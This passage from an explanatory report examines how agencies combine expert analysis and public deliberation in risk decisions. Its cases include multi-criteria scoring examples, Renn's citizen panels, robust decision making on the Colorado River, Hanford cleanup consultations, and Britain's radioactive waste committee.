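|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A's scores | 80 | 40 | 20 | | |
| Option B's scores | 50 | 70 | 60 | | |
| First group's weights | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 62 | 57 |
| Second group's weights | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 44 | 60 |

For the first group, A's total is 0.6 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.1 × 20 = 62, and A wins. For the second group, B wins easily. If both groups keep the weight on cost at 0.3, A wins whenever safety's weight is above about 0.53. The groups now know that they disagree about whether safety should count for more than about half of the total.

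Sensitivity analysis, which means varying an input to see whether the conclusion changes, can find such turning points. Small changes can be enough to reverse a ranking. In an example from the UK government, the top option leads 85 to 78.5. When participants raise the weight on one criterion from 50 to 60 percent and lower the weights on two others, that option falls behind, 82.5 to 83.

The work of specialists and participants overlaps more than the formula suggests. A toxicologist can estimate that an option will cause four deaths a year, but turning four deaths into a score is partly a value judgment. Using a straight-line scale, for example, means valuing each prevented death equally. Participants therefore need a say in how analysts construct the scales as well as in the weights.

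### Deciding which research to do

Now suppose that A's safety score could be anywhere from 60 to 95. With the first group's weights, A's total ranges from 50 to 71. B's total is 57, so A loses if its safety score is below about 72, and more research on A's safety could change this group's choice. With the second group's weights, A's total ranges from 38 to 48.5, well below B's 60, so more research on A's safety could not change that group's choice.

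Analysts can also use value-of-information analysis to estimate how much the research would be worth. If every safety score between 60 and 95 is equally likely, the research has a one-in-three chance of leading the first group to switch to B. When it did, the group would gain 3.5 points on average. Perfect information about A's safety is therefore worth about 1.2 points to the first group and nothing to the second. Each group can compare that value with the money and time the research would take.

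People's values help decide which science is worth doing, so two groups can disagree in good faith about whether to commission a study. The group that wants the study has a sound reason to ask for it, and the other may well suspect that group of stalling.

In the early 1980s, environmentalists and industry groups argued about how thoroughly to clean the soil around electrical transformers that had leaked toxic chemicals called PCBs. The environmentalists wanted to remove all detectable PCBs, down to about 5 parts per million. Industry considered 50 safe, and the health studies were too uncertain to settle the question. The two sides eventually decided they would rather have a workable policy than keep arguing, so they agreed on 25 parts per million without resolving the scientific question. They then persuaded EPA and Congress to adopt that level.

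### Two searches for a site

In the late 1980s the Florida Power Corporation wanted to build a 3,000-megawatt coal-fired power station. It expected close public scrutiny and didn't want to pick a site alone and then have to defend it, so it had two groups work on the choice. One consisted of its own managers and staff. The other was an outside advisory group of eight prominent people, including officials, academics, an environmental lawyer and representatives of environmental and business groups. Consultants helped each group choose criteria and weights, then showed each group the other's results.

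The search began with all of Florida and the southern parts of Georgia and Alabama. After ruling out unsuitable land, the company and its consultants had 172 candidate areas. Rounds of scoring cut these to 61, then 21, then 6, and finally to one preferred site and two alternates. The consultants collected detailed data only on the areas that remained, which saved time and money.

The National Academies committee published the weights from the first round in which the advisory group took part. These are the ones that changed most or mattered most:

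| Criterion | Company at first | Advisory group | Company after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption of wetlands | 54 | 15 | 14 |
| Effect on surface water | 11 | 15 | 19 |
| Proximity to disturbed areas | Not used | 19 | 11 |
| Effect on county tax base | 3 | 10 | 11 |
| Proximity to urban areas | 6 | 0 | 11 |

The company had put more than half the weight on wetlands, and its other criteria favoured places far from people. The advisers feared that a remote power station would encourage sprawl. They preferred land that people had already damaged, close to existing settlements where the workers could live. After much discussion they expressed this as a single criterion, "proximity to disturbed areas", and gave it their highest weight. The company then added this criterion to its own list.

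In that round, the advisers' weights selected 59 areas and the company's revised weights selected 57, with 55 in common. The company had already moved most of its weights towards the advisers' weights, so this small difference doesn't measure the advisers' influence.

The National Academies committee called the new criterion pivotal, and the state's official findings support this. The site was about 8,200 acres of phosphate-mining land in Polk County, and the state's 1994 order approving it gives the "disturbed nature of the site" as the ultimate basis for the choice. Florida Power Corporation later filed the order as part of its *Notice of Filing Request for Judicial Notice* (2000). Only rerunning the ranking without the criterion would show how much difference it made.

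The project met little opposition, and two advisers who might normally have fought the company publicly supported the process. It is less clear how much the method contributed to this. The land around the site was almost all mines, with one mobile home about two miles from the planned generators. The search had been for a coal plant site, but the first units the state approved burned natural gas. The company kept expanding the site, and the Florida Public Service Commission expected a third unit to open there by December 2005. The eight advisers were prominent people rather than a cross-section of the public, and to save time they began with criteria that the consultants and company staff had drafted.

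A smaller exercise at Sandia National Laboratories, in New Mexico, involved more people without technical training. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis as a Framework for Public Participation* (Merkhofer, Conway and Anderson, 1996) describes how about 20 people met for two days to choose where to store hazardous waste from cleanup work. Sandia's specialists rated five possible sites and explained their reasoning. The outsiders then rated the sites too, and everyone set their own weights for the criteria. The organisers did not average people's ratings or weights, so they could tell whether two people disagreed about the facts or about values. One outsider, who called his own weights "less arrogant", objected that the specialists had given too little weight to distance from homes.

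One site came first or tied for first whichever group's ratings and weights the organisers used, although it never led by more than about a point out of 100. Everyone accepted it, partly because, as Merkhofer and colleagues acknowledge, the ranking hardly depended on the weights. The exercise is good evidence that people without technical training can use the method, but it did not test what happens when the weights decide the result, as they do for options A and B. Somebody then has to decide whose weights count. The National Academies committee knew of no acceptable formula for combining different people's weights, and asked whether the people who would bear the risk should count for more.

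### Where the scoring rule fails

Because the rule adds up scores, a large enough gain on one criterion can make up for a loss on any other. Some people refuse to make certain trades, however large the gain. Early in the Cold War, US agencies carried out radiation experiments, some without the subjects' informed consent, and justified this on grounds of national security. The public was outraged when it found out, and giving consent a higher weight in the agencies' calculations would probably not have satisfied many people.

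Putting prices on everything has the same limitation. According to *Valuing the Environment for Decisionmaking* in *Issues in Science and Technology*, economists can estimate a money value for clean air as long as people are willing to give up some market goods to get it. A partial solution is to rule out unacceptable options before scoring the rest, as siting studies often do with national parks. This works only if participants can agree on what is unacceptable and some options are left.

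The rule also assumes that the criteria are independent. If a group scores sites on both distance from homes and the number of people exposed, a remote site gets credit twice for much the same advantage. The value of one thing can also depend on another. A flood siren is worth little without an evacuation route, but the rule gives it the same points either way. The UK government advises facilitators to listen for participants who say that their score on one criterion "depends on" another.

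The value of one option can also depend on which others are chosen. Before Yucca Mountain became the only candidate for the US nuclear waste repository, analysts scored five sites so that the Department of Energy could choose three to investigate. The British manual *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009) recounts that the department chose the sites ranked first, third and fifth. Passing over a higher-ranked site could have been reasonable, because investigating two very similar sites would waste money, and the best set of three may not be the three that rank highest individually. But when the decision analyst Ralph Keeney looked for the best combination, it did not include the fifth-ranked site. Congress investigated the department's decision process, and opponents filed 46 lawsuits.

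Extreme harms cause the most trouble because the total can depend almost entirely on a probability that nobody knows. The sociologist William Freudenburg illustrated this with a hazard whose probability is most likely 1 in 1 million, but has a 10 percent chance of being 1 in 1 billion and a 10 percent chance of being 1 in 1,000. The average, weighted by how likely each figure is, is slightly more than 1 in 10,000, or about a hundred times the most likely figure. Almost all of that average comes from the 1 in 1,000 possibility.

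Suppose option A carries this hazard, and the first group considers the catastrophe as bad as losing a million points. If the probability is 1 in 1 million, A loses one point and still beats B by 61 to 57. If it is 1 in 10,000, A loses 100 points and falls well below B. The group's choice now depends on how much credence it gives to the higher probability, and experts may have no evidence on that. AI risk models face this difficulty because no AI catastrophe has yet happened from which to estimate a frequency.

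The National Academies committee thought that analysts should sometimes not give a number. Its example was the possibility that greenhouse gases would shut down the ocean circulation that keeps northern Europe warm. Neither the probability nor the range of consequences was understood well enough, and a numerical estimate would only have confused people. In such cases, the committee advised analysts to describe the important scenarios without assigning them probabilities. Methods for deep uncertainty start from such scenarios and look for options that do tolerably well in most of them.

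## How results are combined and the process is closed

When two groups weight the same scores differently, somebody has to turn the results into advice. The German sociologist Ortwin Renn proposed dividing the work among interest groups, experts and randomly chosen citizens, building on the citizens' panels that Peter Dienel had designed in the early 1970s. *Public Participation in Decision Making* (Renn, Webler and colleagues, 1993) sets out the procedure, known as the three-step model.

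### From interest groups to citizens

The organisers first interview representatives of each interest group. They use the interviews to draw a value tree for each group, a diagram with broad aims such as health at the top and measurable criteria below. Each group corrects its tree until it is satisfied, and the organisers then merge the trees. A group that thinks a criterion is irrelevant can give it a weight of zero, so everyone can accept the merged tree without agreeing on what matters.

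Interest groups supply the list of criteria and return later as witnesses, but they don't score the options or set the final weights. Renn and colleagues expected that the groups would choose scores and weights to support the option they already favoured.

Experts then estimate how each option would perform on each criterion, using a group Delphi, in which they argue face to face over a day or two. In an ordinary Delphi, experts answer questionnaires anonymously over several months and see a summary of the other answers after each round. For a group Delphi, the organisers divide the experts at random into groups of three or four. Each group fills in the same questionnaire, aiming for agreement but recording minority votes. Everyone then meets, and the groups whose ratings are furthest from the median have to defend them. The organisers reshuffle the groups and repeat this until the answers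 stop changing or the experts have no new arguments.

This separates real disagreements from misunderstandings, but participants lose their anonymity. A junior scientist may not want to contradict a famous one, and having to defend an unusual rating in front of colleagues could push people towards the median even if they haven't changed their minds.

The experts give the citizens a profile of each option, with the range of defensible estimates on each criterion and the reasons for the outlying ones. Where the experts disagree, scientists from each side explain on video how they read the data, and the citizens can ask further questions or request more analysis. If half the experts expected a landfill to cause two illnesses a year and the other half expected twenty, the average of eleven would match nobody's estimate and would not show why they disagree, which might be that only one side trusts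 the clay under the site to hold. The National Academies committee observed that nobody tries to give the panel a single authoritative summary and that there is "apparently, no need for one".

Video can also introduce a bias. If 28 experts agree and two do not, giving both sides recordings of equal length will make the profession look evenly divided. The written profile can correct this if the citizens read it.

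A panel has 20 to 25 members, who are paid for their time and meet for three to five days. They may add criteria to the tree but not delete any. Each member weights the criteria and rates the options, and the staff calculate the totals. If a member's total favours one option and their overall judgment favours another, the staff point out the difference and the member looks for the reason, such as a value that the tree left out. The recommendation rests on the overall judgment rather than the total, so people who refuse certain trade-offs have a way to say so, which a scoring rule alone would not give them.

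### Energy, sludge and waste

In 1982 the West German research ministry commissioned a study of four energy scenarios that a parliamentary commission had drawn up. Thirteen interest groups produced 141 criteria, and about 30 experts estimated how each scenario would perform on them. Then about 600 citizens from seven communities met in 24 panels for four days each. The panels unanimously rejected the scenario with a high energy supply and preferred conservation. They considered nuclear power undesirable but necessary for the time being, and wanted stricter environmental rules for fossil fuels even if energy cost more.

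Only one in five people invited took part. They resembled the population in age, sex and education, but hardly any were self-employed, presumably because few of them could spare four days. Decades later, *Methods for Fair Citizen Participation* (2026), an announcement by the research institute RIFS of a book that Renn edited with Webler and Pia-Johanna Schweizer, warns that random selection can leave out the most marginalised people. The editors recommend reaching them separately, for example through focus groups.

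The energy study's advisory board approved of the value tree and the group Delphi but was reluctant to accept the citizens' recommendations as legitimate. Some reviewers doubted that untrained people could handle the science, and others objected that panel members aren't accountable to anyone. Renn and colleagues replied that panels should advise elected officials, not replace them. The ministry had wanted to know what informed citizens would prefer, so the study provides stronger evidence that panels can produce a considered answer than it does that governments will act on it.

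An attempt in New Jersey in 1988 and 1989 went differently. The state's environment department wanted citizens to recommend conditions for spreading sewage sludge on a university research farm. Nine experts in a group Delphi were convinced that residents would worry about smells, traffic and groundwater. The residents were more concerned that their farming community would become known as a waste dump and that pollutants would build up in the soil. Those who owned land next to the farm did not want the project under any conditions. The citizens dismissed the facilitators, met on their own and rejected the proposal, and the university withdrew it.

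Renn and colleagues attributed this partly to American distrust of ready-made procedures. A simpler explanation is that the department had asked how to spread the sludge, while the residents wanted to discuss whether to spread it at all. Renn and colleagues concluded that panels do not suit yes-or-no decisions. They also concluded that panels do not suit risks that fall mainly on one group, because that group will not accept randomly chosen people as its negotiators.

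The Northern Black Forest in Germany was a hard case by this standard. Three counties and the city of Pforzheim needed sites for a waste incinerator and two other treatment plants. *Implementing Structured Participation for Regional Level Waste Management Planning* (Schneider, Oppermann and Renn, 1998) describes how about 200 residents of the 16 candidate communities formed ten panels, each with the same number of members from every community. Each panel reached a unanimous ranking, and delegates from all ten then combined the rankings into a joint recommendation.

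This suggests that people can agree on who should bear a burden if they have many sites to compare and every candidate community takes part. It is weaker evidence for the full three-step model, because the organisers ran out of time and dropped the group Delphi. The local parliaments had still not made a final decision in 1998. Löfstedt (2005), in *Germany and the Waste Incinerator in the North Black Forest*, found that the main parties eventually agreed on a site, although the public deeply distrusted the incinerator's proposers and local politicians were at first hostile to the panels.

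### Deliberating about how a plan could fail

A group Delphi works only if experts can give a range for each outcome. Under deep uncertainty, they may not even agree on the model. In robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, David Groves and colleagues developed at RAND, an American research institute, analysts start with a plan and look for the assumptions under which it would fail. Normally, analysts ask people to agree on assumptions first and then calculate the best plan.

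Participants first list the uncertainties, the available actions and the results they care about. Analysts link these in a model and test each plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. A search program then looks for a short description of the combinations in which the plan fails.

Suppose a town tests a new levee in 1,000 simulated futures, and it fails in 300 of them. A computer search of the results shows that 270 of the failures occur when storms become at least 15 percent heavier and building continues upstream. That combination occurs in 320 of the futures. In the other 680, the levee fails only 30 times. The town can now discuss whether the combination is likely enough to pay for protection against it, or whether it could stop the building upstream. Residents don't have to agree on an exact probability of heavier storms. Specialists call this process "deliberation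 with analysis" because people keep revising the plan as they learn how it fails.

The Colorado River supplies water to nearly 40 million people in the south-western United States. In 2010 the seven states that share it and the Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that manages its dams, began studying whether the river could meet demand until 2060. Analysts combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of operating rules, which made 23,508 futures. The flow sequences came from historical records, evidence of ancient climates, and climate models.

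The analysts concentrated on two kinds of failure. One was Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, falling below an elevation of 1,000 feet. The other was the upper states passing on an average of less than 7.5 million acre-feet of water a year to the lower states over ten years. (An acre-foot would cover an acre to a depth of one foot.) Under existing management, the lower states were in danger if the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and its flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. Such conditions had already occurred in the historical record, so people could take them seriously without trusting a climate model.

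Participants then put together packages of measures such as desalination, water reuse and conservation. One package favoured reliable supply and another the environment. A third included every measure from those two, and a fourth only the measures they shared. In the simulations, managers introduced the next measure only when reservoir levels or recent flows fell below a trigger, which avoided spending money on measures that would be unnecessary in a wet future. The fourth package shows how the method can help people with different priorities find steps they would all take.

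The Bureau of Reclamation used related methods to replace the operating rules, due to expire in 2026, for the river's two largest reservoirs. In training materials including *Post-2026 Integrated Technical Education Workgroup Session 6* (2023), it taught interested parties to compare strategies without first deciding how likely each future was. The Bureau's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), part of the draft plan, explains that analysts judged each option by how well it met its goals over a broad range of flows, and by the flows in which it was likely to fail. The Bureau avoided probabilities because scientists did not agree on how likely the different flows were. For the final plan, analysts used the modelling software RiverWare to run each option through 400 flow sequences, according to an abstract (2026) for a RiverWare user meeting.

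A plan's score still depends on which sequences the analysts choose. If they add more dry ones, a plan that fails in droughts will look worse, even though the river hasn't changed. When analysts leave out probabilities, some of the judgment about likelihood therefore moves into their choice of sequences, and participants need a say in that choice too.

Conservation groups welcomed the method and called the draft an important step forward because it no longer assumed that the river would soon recover (Audubon, 2026). But while simulations can show how dry the river must become before a plan fails, they cannot determine which state should give up water. The states' negotiations had been stalled for years by the time the federal government released its final plan in July 2026 (Cohen, 2026). The plan imposed cuts on Arizona, California and Nevada but made reductions upstream voluntary (Bolster,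 2026).

### Ending the discussion

Closure is the decision to stop one part of the process and move on, though people may return to it later. The organisation in charge has to make this decision, because laws and budgets set deadlines. The National Academies committee advised such organisations to get participants to accept a rule for closure in advance. People who have accepted the rule find it harder to call the result illegitimate.

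The choice of closure rule affects who has power. In a group of 18, the number that negotiated the drinking water rules, ten people can settle a question by majority vote. A few members can't stall the group, but the losing eight may be the ones who bear the risk. Under consensus, which regulatory negotiations use, each participant has a veto. A minority can't be overruled, but anyone who benefits from the existing situation can block a change to it. The half veto is a compromise in which any two participants together can stop a decision. One person can't hold up the group, but an interest with only one seat can't block a decision without an ally. The small water suppliers' negotiator, who walked out, would have needed one. Arguments about closure rules therefore also involve how many seats each side gets.

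A group can use different rules for different questions, perhaps a majority vote for its timetable and consensus for matters members consider fundamental. It can also agree on a deadline or a budget. A deadline protects people who need a decision soon or can't keep attending meetings indefinitely, but it also gives an advantage to anyone who would be content with what happens if the talks fail.

An agency that closes a discussion too early may lose the trust it has built up and end up in court. The committee said there is good reason to wait if some people have not yet had a fair hearing, or if important information and concerns have yet to come out. Schneider and colleagues concluded that the delegates who combined the ten rankings in the Black Forest had needed more time. They also recommended telling participants from the start how the authorities will use their advice, which was difficult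 to arrange there because several local parliaments shared the decision.

Waiting too long to close the process rewards parties who call for more study as a delaying tactic. The National Academies committee advised patience with people struggling to find a solution for the common good. If the organisers expect some parties to prolong the process for their own benefit, they can impose a limit once everyone has presented their information and views. It takes judgment to distinguish sincere effort from stalling, and an impatient agency will be tempted to mistake one for the other.

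Agency officials who don't want to decide can also stall by saying that the science is not ready. The committee thought this would be difficult to correct from inside the agency, and relied on the interested parties, the courts, legislators and other parts of the government to notice. Any of them can ask the agency which result would change its decision. If the agency can't name one, it has no good analytic reason to wait.

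The Colorado plan shows that an agency can meet a deadline without settling everything. The Interior Department (2026) issued its decision on 21 August, setting operating guidelines for 2027 and 2028 only and a ten-year framework for writing later ones. The reservoirs will have rules when the old ones expire, but the states will soon have to resume arguing.

### Five tests of success

The 1996 committee considered each of its five tests necessary and none of them sufficient. They differ in how far an outsider can check them:

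| Test | What it requires | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the science right | Sound data and methods, plausible assumptions and a fair account of uncertainty | Outside specialists |
| Getting the right science | Analysis of the concerns that matter most to the decision | Outsiders, by comparing the concerns people raised with those analysts studied |
| Getting the right participation | Enough breadth to bring in the important information and viewpoints | Outsiders, by looking for missing groups |
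| Getting the participation right | Officials and affected parties are satisfied that the process took account of them | Mainly the participants |
| An accurate, balanced and informative synthesis | A faithful account of knowledge and disagreement that leaves the parties satisfied that they are adequately informed | Outsiders for accuracy, participants for the rest |

Even when a test depends on participants' satisfaction, outsiders can check part of it. For example, they can compare early and late drafts of a study plan to see whether participants changed the question. But the National Research Council went further in its closing principles and described risk characterization as an activity "the success of which depends on the satisfaction of decision participants".

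Judging the process by participants' satisfaction makes sense if the aim is to answer their questions, because they are the best judges of whether those questions were answered. But it is a weak test of whether the answers are true. At Hanford, agreeing on the tritium milestone did not make it feasible. People may also be satisfied because the result suits them or because the facilitator was kind. Sometimes the most dissatisfied person has already left, as in the drinking water negotiation.

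Agreement between panels is better evidence than one panel's satisfaction, but the difference is smaller than it seems. The ten Black Forest panels worked within the same project and on the same shortlist of sites, so all ten could have missed a good site that a consultant had wrongly excluded. Dissatisfaction is just as hard to interpret. The New Jersey residents' rejection of the sludge project is weak evidence about whether the experts had estimated its risks correctly.

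According to the committee, a process has to pass all five tests, so participants' satisfaction can't make up for bad science. But some tests are easier to apply than others. An agency can use a questionnaire at the last meeting to find out whether participants are satisfied, while an estimate of a rare disaster may go unchecked for decades. This makes satisfaction the more convenient measure for an agency that wants to report a success.

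The National Research Council wanted agencies to agree on evaluation criteria with the interested and affected parties, keep case files in a standard format, and run experiments on how the design of a process affects its results.

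## How agencies have used the approach

The Hanford site in Washington State covers 560 square miles beside the Columbia River. From 1944 to 1987 the US Department of Energy (DOE) and its predecessors made material for nuclear weapons there, leaving radioactive and chemical waste that could reach the river for thousands of years. DOE twice invited its critics at Hanford to help shape the analysis. The first attempt went well, and the second ended with the critics trusting DOE less than they had a few months earlier.

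### Planning Hanford's future

By the early 1990s DOE had to prepare an environmental impact statement on the cleanup. The first step in such a study is scoping, when the agency decides which effects are significant enough to analyse. For scoping, DOE worked with EPA, the states of Washington and Oregon, and county and tribal governments to list possible members for a Future Site Uses Working Group.

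The organisers interviewed every candidate on the list before designing the process, asking what would make it succeed and who else should take part. According to the National Academies, the candidates wanted a wide range of viewpoints, shared information about the site, and a commitment from the agencies to use the results. The members then wrote their own charter with help from professional facilitators.

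They decided to describe possible uses for each part of Hanford, and the cleanup each use would require, rather than try to agree on what the site should become. Land that the public can enter freely has to be much cleaner than land that stays fenced off, so the amount of cleanup needed depends on who will be there afterwards.

The group met five times over six months. Members asked for the information they needed and heard 34 presentations by teams of experts. They lacked the time and money to commission studies, so they listed the gaps they found. They also asked DOE to consider effects that a health assessment could easily miss, such as those on regional jobs and on tribes' access to religious sites under their treaties. They presented a draft at eight open houses in the two states and revised it in response to comments.

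DOE put the group's entire report into the scoping chapter of its draft statement. A year after the group disbanded, DOE called the members back to check that its staff had understood them. It later required similar groups at all its cleanup sites.

This is good evidence that people with opposed interests can formulate a problem together. But the members could agree partly because they listed possible futures without choosing one and didn't rank the effects they wanted studied. Nobody had to say, for example, how many jobs would justify leaving a piece of land contaminated. In 1996 the National Academies committee could not yet tell whether the exercise would change the cleanup.

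### The Columbia River assessment

The second attempt concerned the effects of Hanford's waste on the river. DOE had produced a plan for evaluating these in 1993, but it did not satisfy the regulators, the tribes or most public interest groups. DOE, EPA and Washington State therefore agreed to carry out a new study, the Columbia River Comprehensive Impact Assessment. *The Challenge of Building Technical and Stakeholder Credibility* (Holland 1999) describes the study in detail from the point of view of the state's Department of Ecology, which had pressed DOE to involve outsiders.

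For the first two years, DOE mostly wrote proposals and tried to persuade others to accept them. It held workshops, listed more than 4,500 relevant documents and released classified ones. These steps reduced the suspicion that it was hiding data, but the three tribes involved, the Nez Perce, the Umatilla and the Yakama, still felt they had no real part in the study. DOE at first refused independent technical reviewers, but it eventually agreed to let a neutral party choose six and each tribe appoint one more. Holland concluded that peer review does little to reassure outsiders unless they trust the reviewers.

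In August 1995 a new DOE project manager proposed bringing the critics into the study's management. Representatives of the tribes, the regulators, Oregon's energy department and the Hanford Advisory Board joined DOE on a team that met weekly for two years. The team soon divided its work between guiding a quick screening assessment of the river's current condition and writing a separate document on what a comprehensive assessment would have to include.

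In the screening assessment, the team took part in choices that analysts usually make alone. It worked with the contractors to select 28 of 326 radioactive and chemical substances for study. The main contractor had cut a list of 368 plant and animal species to 93. The team added 88 more, and then the two sides agreed on criteria that reduced the combined list to 43.

They also settled on 12 exposure scenarios, descriptions of how a person might come into contact with the contamination. The contractor drafted seven, covering industrial workers, visitors and residents, and the tribal representatives wrote the other five to reflect Native American ways of life. The scenarios strongly affect the result. Even if its chemistry is good, a model that assumes people eat river fish occasionally can't show the danger to a family that eats them every day.

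The requirements document was far more ambitious. The team wanted DOE to study the combined effect of all Hanford's contaminants on health, wildlife, culture and the regional economy, for as long as the contaminants remained hazardous. In July 1997 DOE replied that it agreed cumulative effects needed to be assessed but considered the team's plan premature, inefficient and in conflict with other priorities. It said it would do some of the work within its own groundwater project, where it alone would make the decisions. According to Holland, the trust that had taken two years to build "was shattered within two months".

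### Fairness and competence

Kinney and Leschine (2002), in *A Procedural Evaluation of an Analytic‐Deliberative Process*, judged the river assessment by Thomas Webler's two standards for public participation, fairness and competence. A process is fair if everyone affected has an equal chance to attend, raise issues, question others and share in the decisions. It is competent if participants have the information and procedures they need to reach the best understanding available at the time.

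Webler based these standards on the work of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people can accept a claim with good reason only if others have been free to challenge it. The right kind of challenge depends on the claim. If a contractor claims that little of a chemical is reaching the river, others can question the measurements. If a tribe claims that DOE has a duty to protect its fishing for as long as the waste is dangerous, others can ask where the duty comes from, how far it extends and what it would require DOE to give up.

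Kinney and Leschine found that neither factual claims nor claims about what was right had been properly tested. The representatives of the tribes and interest groups lacked the technical resources to make or challenge factual claims, and DOE and its contractors did not challenge the tribes' claims about what was right.

DOE's silence about what a tribe said it was owed may have looked like respect, but it did not necessarily mean that DOE accepted the duty. According to Kinney and Leschine, the two sides never resolved what "comprehensive" meant, or how much the cleanup was likely to reduce the risk. DOE then raised objections about cost and authority in a letter, after the others had spent two years writing requirements. Arguing about these issues in 1995 would have been unpleasant, but it might have led to a smaller study that DOE was willing to pay for. Holland reports that most members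 were willing to work within reasonable funding limits.

Holland was more positive about the outsiders' technical contribution. He thought they had learned the issues slowly but well, and that their involvement had made the study more scientifically credible. This is compatible with Kinney and Leschine's findings. The tribal representatives' knowledge of how their people used the river improved the scenarios, but they could not have checked the contractor's calculations without technical staff of their own, or experts like those EPA had supplied in the drinking water negotiation.

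### Britain starts again

In 1997 the British government upheld a decision to refuse permission for an underground laboratory near Sellafield, in north-west England. The laboratory would have tested whether the rock was suitable for a nuclear waste repository. Protests had already defeated earlier searches for a site, so the refusal left Britain with no long-term plan for its more dangerous radioactive waste. That waste would eventually total about 478,000 cubic metres, including what existing plants had yet to produce.

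In 2003 the government appointed the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) to recommend a method of dealing with the waste that would protect people and "inspire public confidence". Choosing a site was not part of its job. Gordon MacKerron chaired the committee, whose members had backgrounds in science, economics, ethics and other fields. CoRWM's *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (2006) describes how the committee drew on Renn's three-step model.

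Members of the public and interested organisations took part in several ways:

| Participants | Number | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' panels | Four panels of 12 to 16 people | Suggested criteria, judged their importance, compared options and commented on draft advice |
| National forum | 20 to 25 people from government, industry, regulators and campaign groups | Commented on the shortlist, weights and draft advice |
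| Local round tables | Eight, covering 14 nuclear sites | Commented on the shortlist, weights and draft advice |
| Groups using a discussion guide | 568 groups | Ranked the main criteria and gave preferred options |
| Schools project | 1,305 students from 15 schools | Ranked the main criteria and gave preferred options |

The organisers recruited the panels for a mix of age, sex and social class, and excluded nuclear workers and members of anti-nuclear groups. Each panel met three times. At the second meeting, the citizens spent a day questioning four or five specialists with different views.

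### Scores and weights for nuclear waste

CoRWM had a shortlist of 14 options, mostly ways to store the waste or bury it deep underground. About 70 specialists in seven panels wrote a scoring scale for each of 27 criteria and then scored the options. They usually did this in front of about ten other specialists, with committee members and scientific observers in the room, and tried to reach agreement.

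Environmental groups had few experts to send, especially to the workshop on safety. CoRWM acknowledged that this might have increased agreement among the specialists. It published the scores for comment, received several hundred responses, and later tested whether the critics' scores would change the result.

The committee members set the weights themselves, in public, using swing weighting. For high-level waste, the most radioactive kind, they also tried a set of weights meant to represent the views of environmental groups in their most demanding form:

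| Criterion | Committee's weight (%) | Weight in the environmental groups' test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety in the first 300 years | 23.3 | 15.6 |
| Security against theft and attack | 23.3 | 15.6 |
| Burden on future generations | 16.0 | 10.7 |
| Flexibility | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| Worker safety | 7.7 | 5.2 |
| Environment | 7.1 | 15.6 |
| Ease of implementation | 4.0 | 10.7 |
| Local amenity, such as noise and traffic | 1.7 | 10.7 |
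| Jobs and local economy | 0.9 | 0.6 |

With the committee's weights, every form of deep burial scored higher than every form of storage. Stores need people to guard, repair and replace them, so they scored badly on the burden they left to later generations and on what would happen if society stopped looking after them. Storage would have scored higher than burial only if flexibility had counted for about 35 percent of the total. In the environmental groups' test, the analysts also lowered burial's scores for burden and flexibility. Burial still ranked first, but underground stores at existing sites scored almost as high.

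The public's influence on the weights is harder to judge. The groups that used the discussion guide ranked the environment as the most important criterion, while the committee ranked it sixth of nine. This may be because the guide asked people how important each criterion was, without swing weighting. Committee members therefore had to convert the public's answers into weights, a job that Renn's model gives to the citizens. CoRWM described its weights as largely consistent with many of the public's views. Since large changes in the weights rarely changed how burial ranked against storage, the conversion probably made little difference to the main result.

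The scoring also left out safety after the first 300 years. This is odd because the waste will be dangerous for many thousands of years, and the usual argument for burying it is that no institution can be expected to guard it for that long. The committee chose this limit because British regulators were unlikely to accept that anyone could maintain a store for longer. The scoring therefore compared the options only over the period when all of them could be working. Members considered later leaks separately, with advice from specialists.

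As a result, the scoring exercise could not settle the most serious disagreement. Greenpeace argued that a repository would inevitably leak and that nobody could reliably predict the consequences. Most specialists thought the right rock would contain the waste. At least one committee member also objected to the assumption that burial relieves future generations of a burden, since a failed repository would create one.

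### From totals to advice

After the scoring, members compared the options as a whole and discussed why their preferences sometimes differed from the totals. The discussion revealed a problem with "phased" disposal, in which the repository stays open for up to several hundred years after the waste goes in. This option had the highest total for high-level waste because some specialists considered it very flexible, and most people on the citizens' panels liked it too. But most committee members doubted that anyone would ever remove the waste, in which case leaving the repository open would mainly create more work for later generations.

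Some members wanted to recommend closing the repository as early as possible. Others felt that the committee should not lightly disregard what the public had told it, and that the community living above the repository should have a say. They could not agree, so they asked the participants in the next round of consultation. This seems a good use of the method, because a total that looked like a technical finding had turned out to rest on a guess about what people would do in a few centuries' time.

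The committee reached its overall position less formally. One member drafted a "rough strategy" that people who disagreed about burial might all support, and the others amended it clause by clause. The draft described burial as the best approach given present knowledge, but called for secure storage in the meantime, research into alternatives, and regular points at which the government could reconsider. Communities would have to volunteer to host a repository, could withdraw up to an agreed point, and would receive a package of benefits. In April 2006 the whole committee endorsed the draft, although one member recorded a "fundamental concern" that nobody had sufficiently demonstrated the long-term safety of burial. The final recommendations followed in July.

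### Did deliberation displace science?

By then, the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee had criticised CoRWM in *Radioactive Waste Management* (2004), declaring "no confidence" in its members' ability to understand the science of some disposal options. The Lords could not see why the government had told CoRWM to start from scratch when experts had already ruled out ideas such as firing the waste into space. After attending one of CoRWM's meetings, they complained that it was spending far too long on how to consult people. They also doubted that the public would take much interest until the government named possible sites.

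Lord Oxburgh, who chaired the inquiry, put the objection more sharply in a 2005 House of Lords debate. The government had chosen CoRWM's members to represent a broad spectrum of opinion. He asked whether the minister would fly in an aircraft if a committee chosen that way had picked the engine design.

The most damaging criticism of CoRWM came from one of its own members, David Ball, a professor of risk management at Middlesex University. He resigned in 2005, soon after the committee took steps that led to the dismissal of its only expert on the health effects of radiation. In *Vox pop is no substitute for scientific expertise*, Ball (2006) wrote that fellow members regularly told him that no two scientists would give the same answer to any question. He said that the committee had rejected a comprehensive risk assessment of the options. He also cited a survey in which most people said they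 would prefer decisions about science and technology to rely on expert advice, which suggests that a committee that played down expertise to please the public had misread what people wanted.

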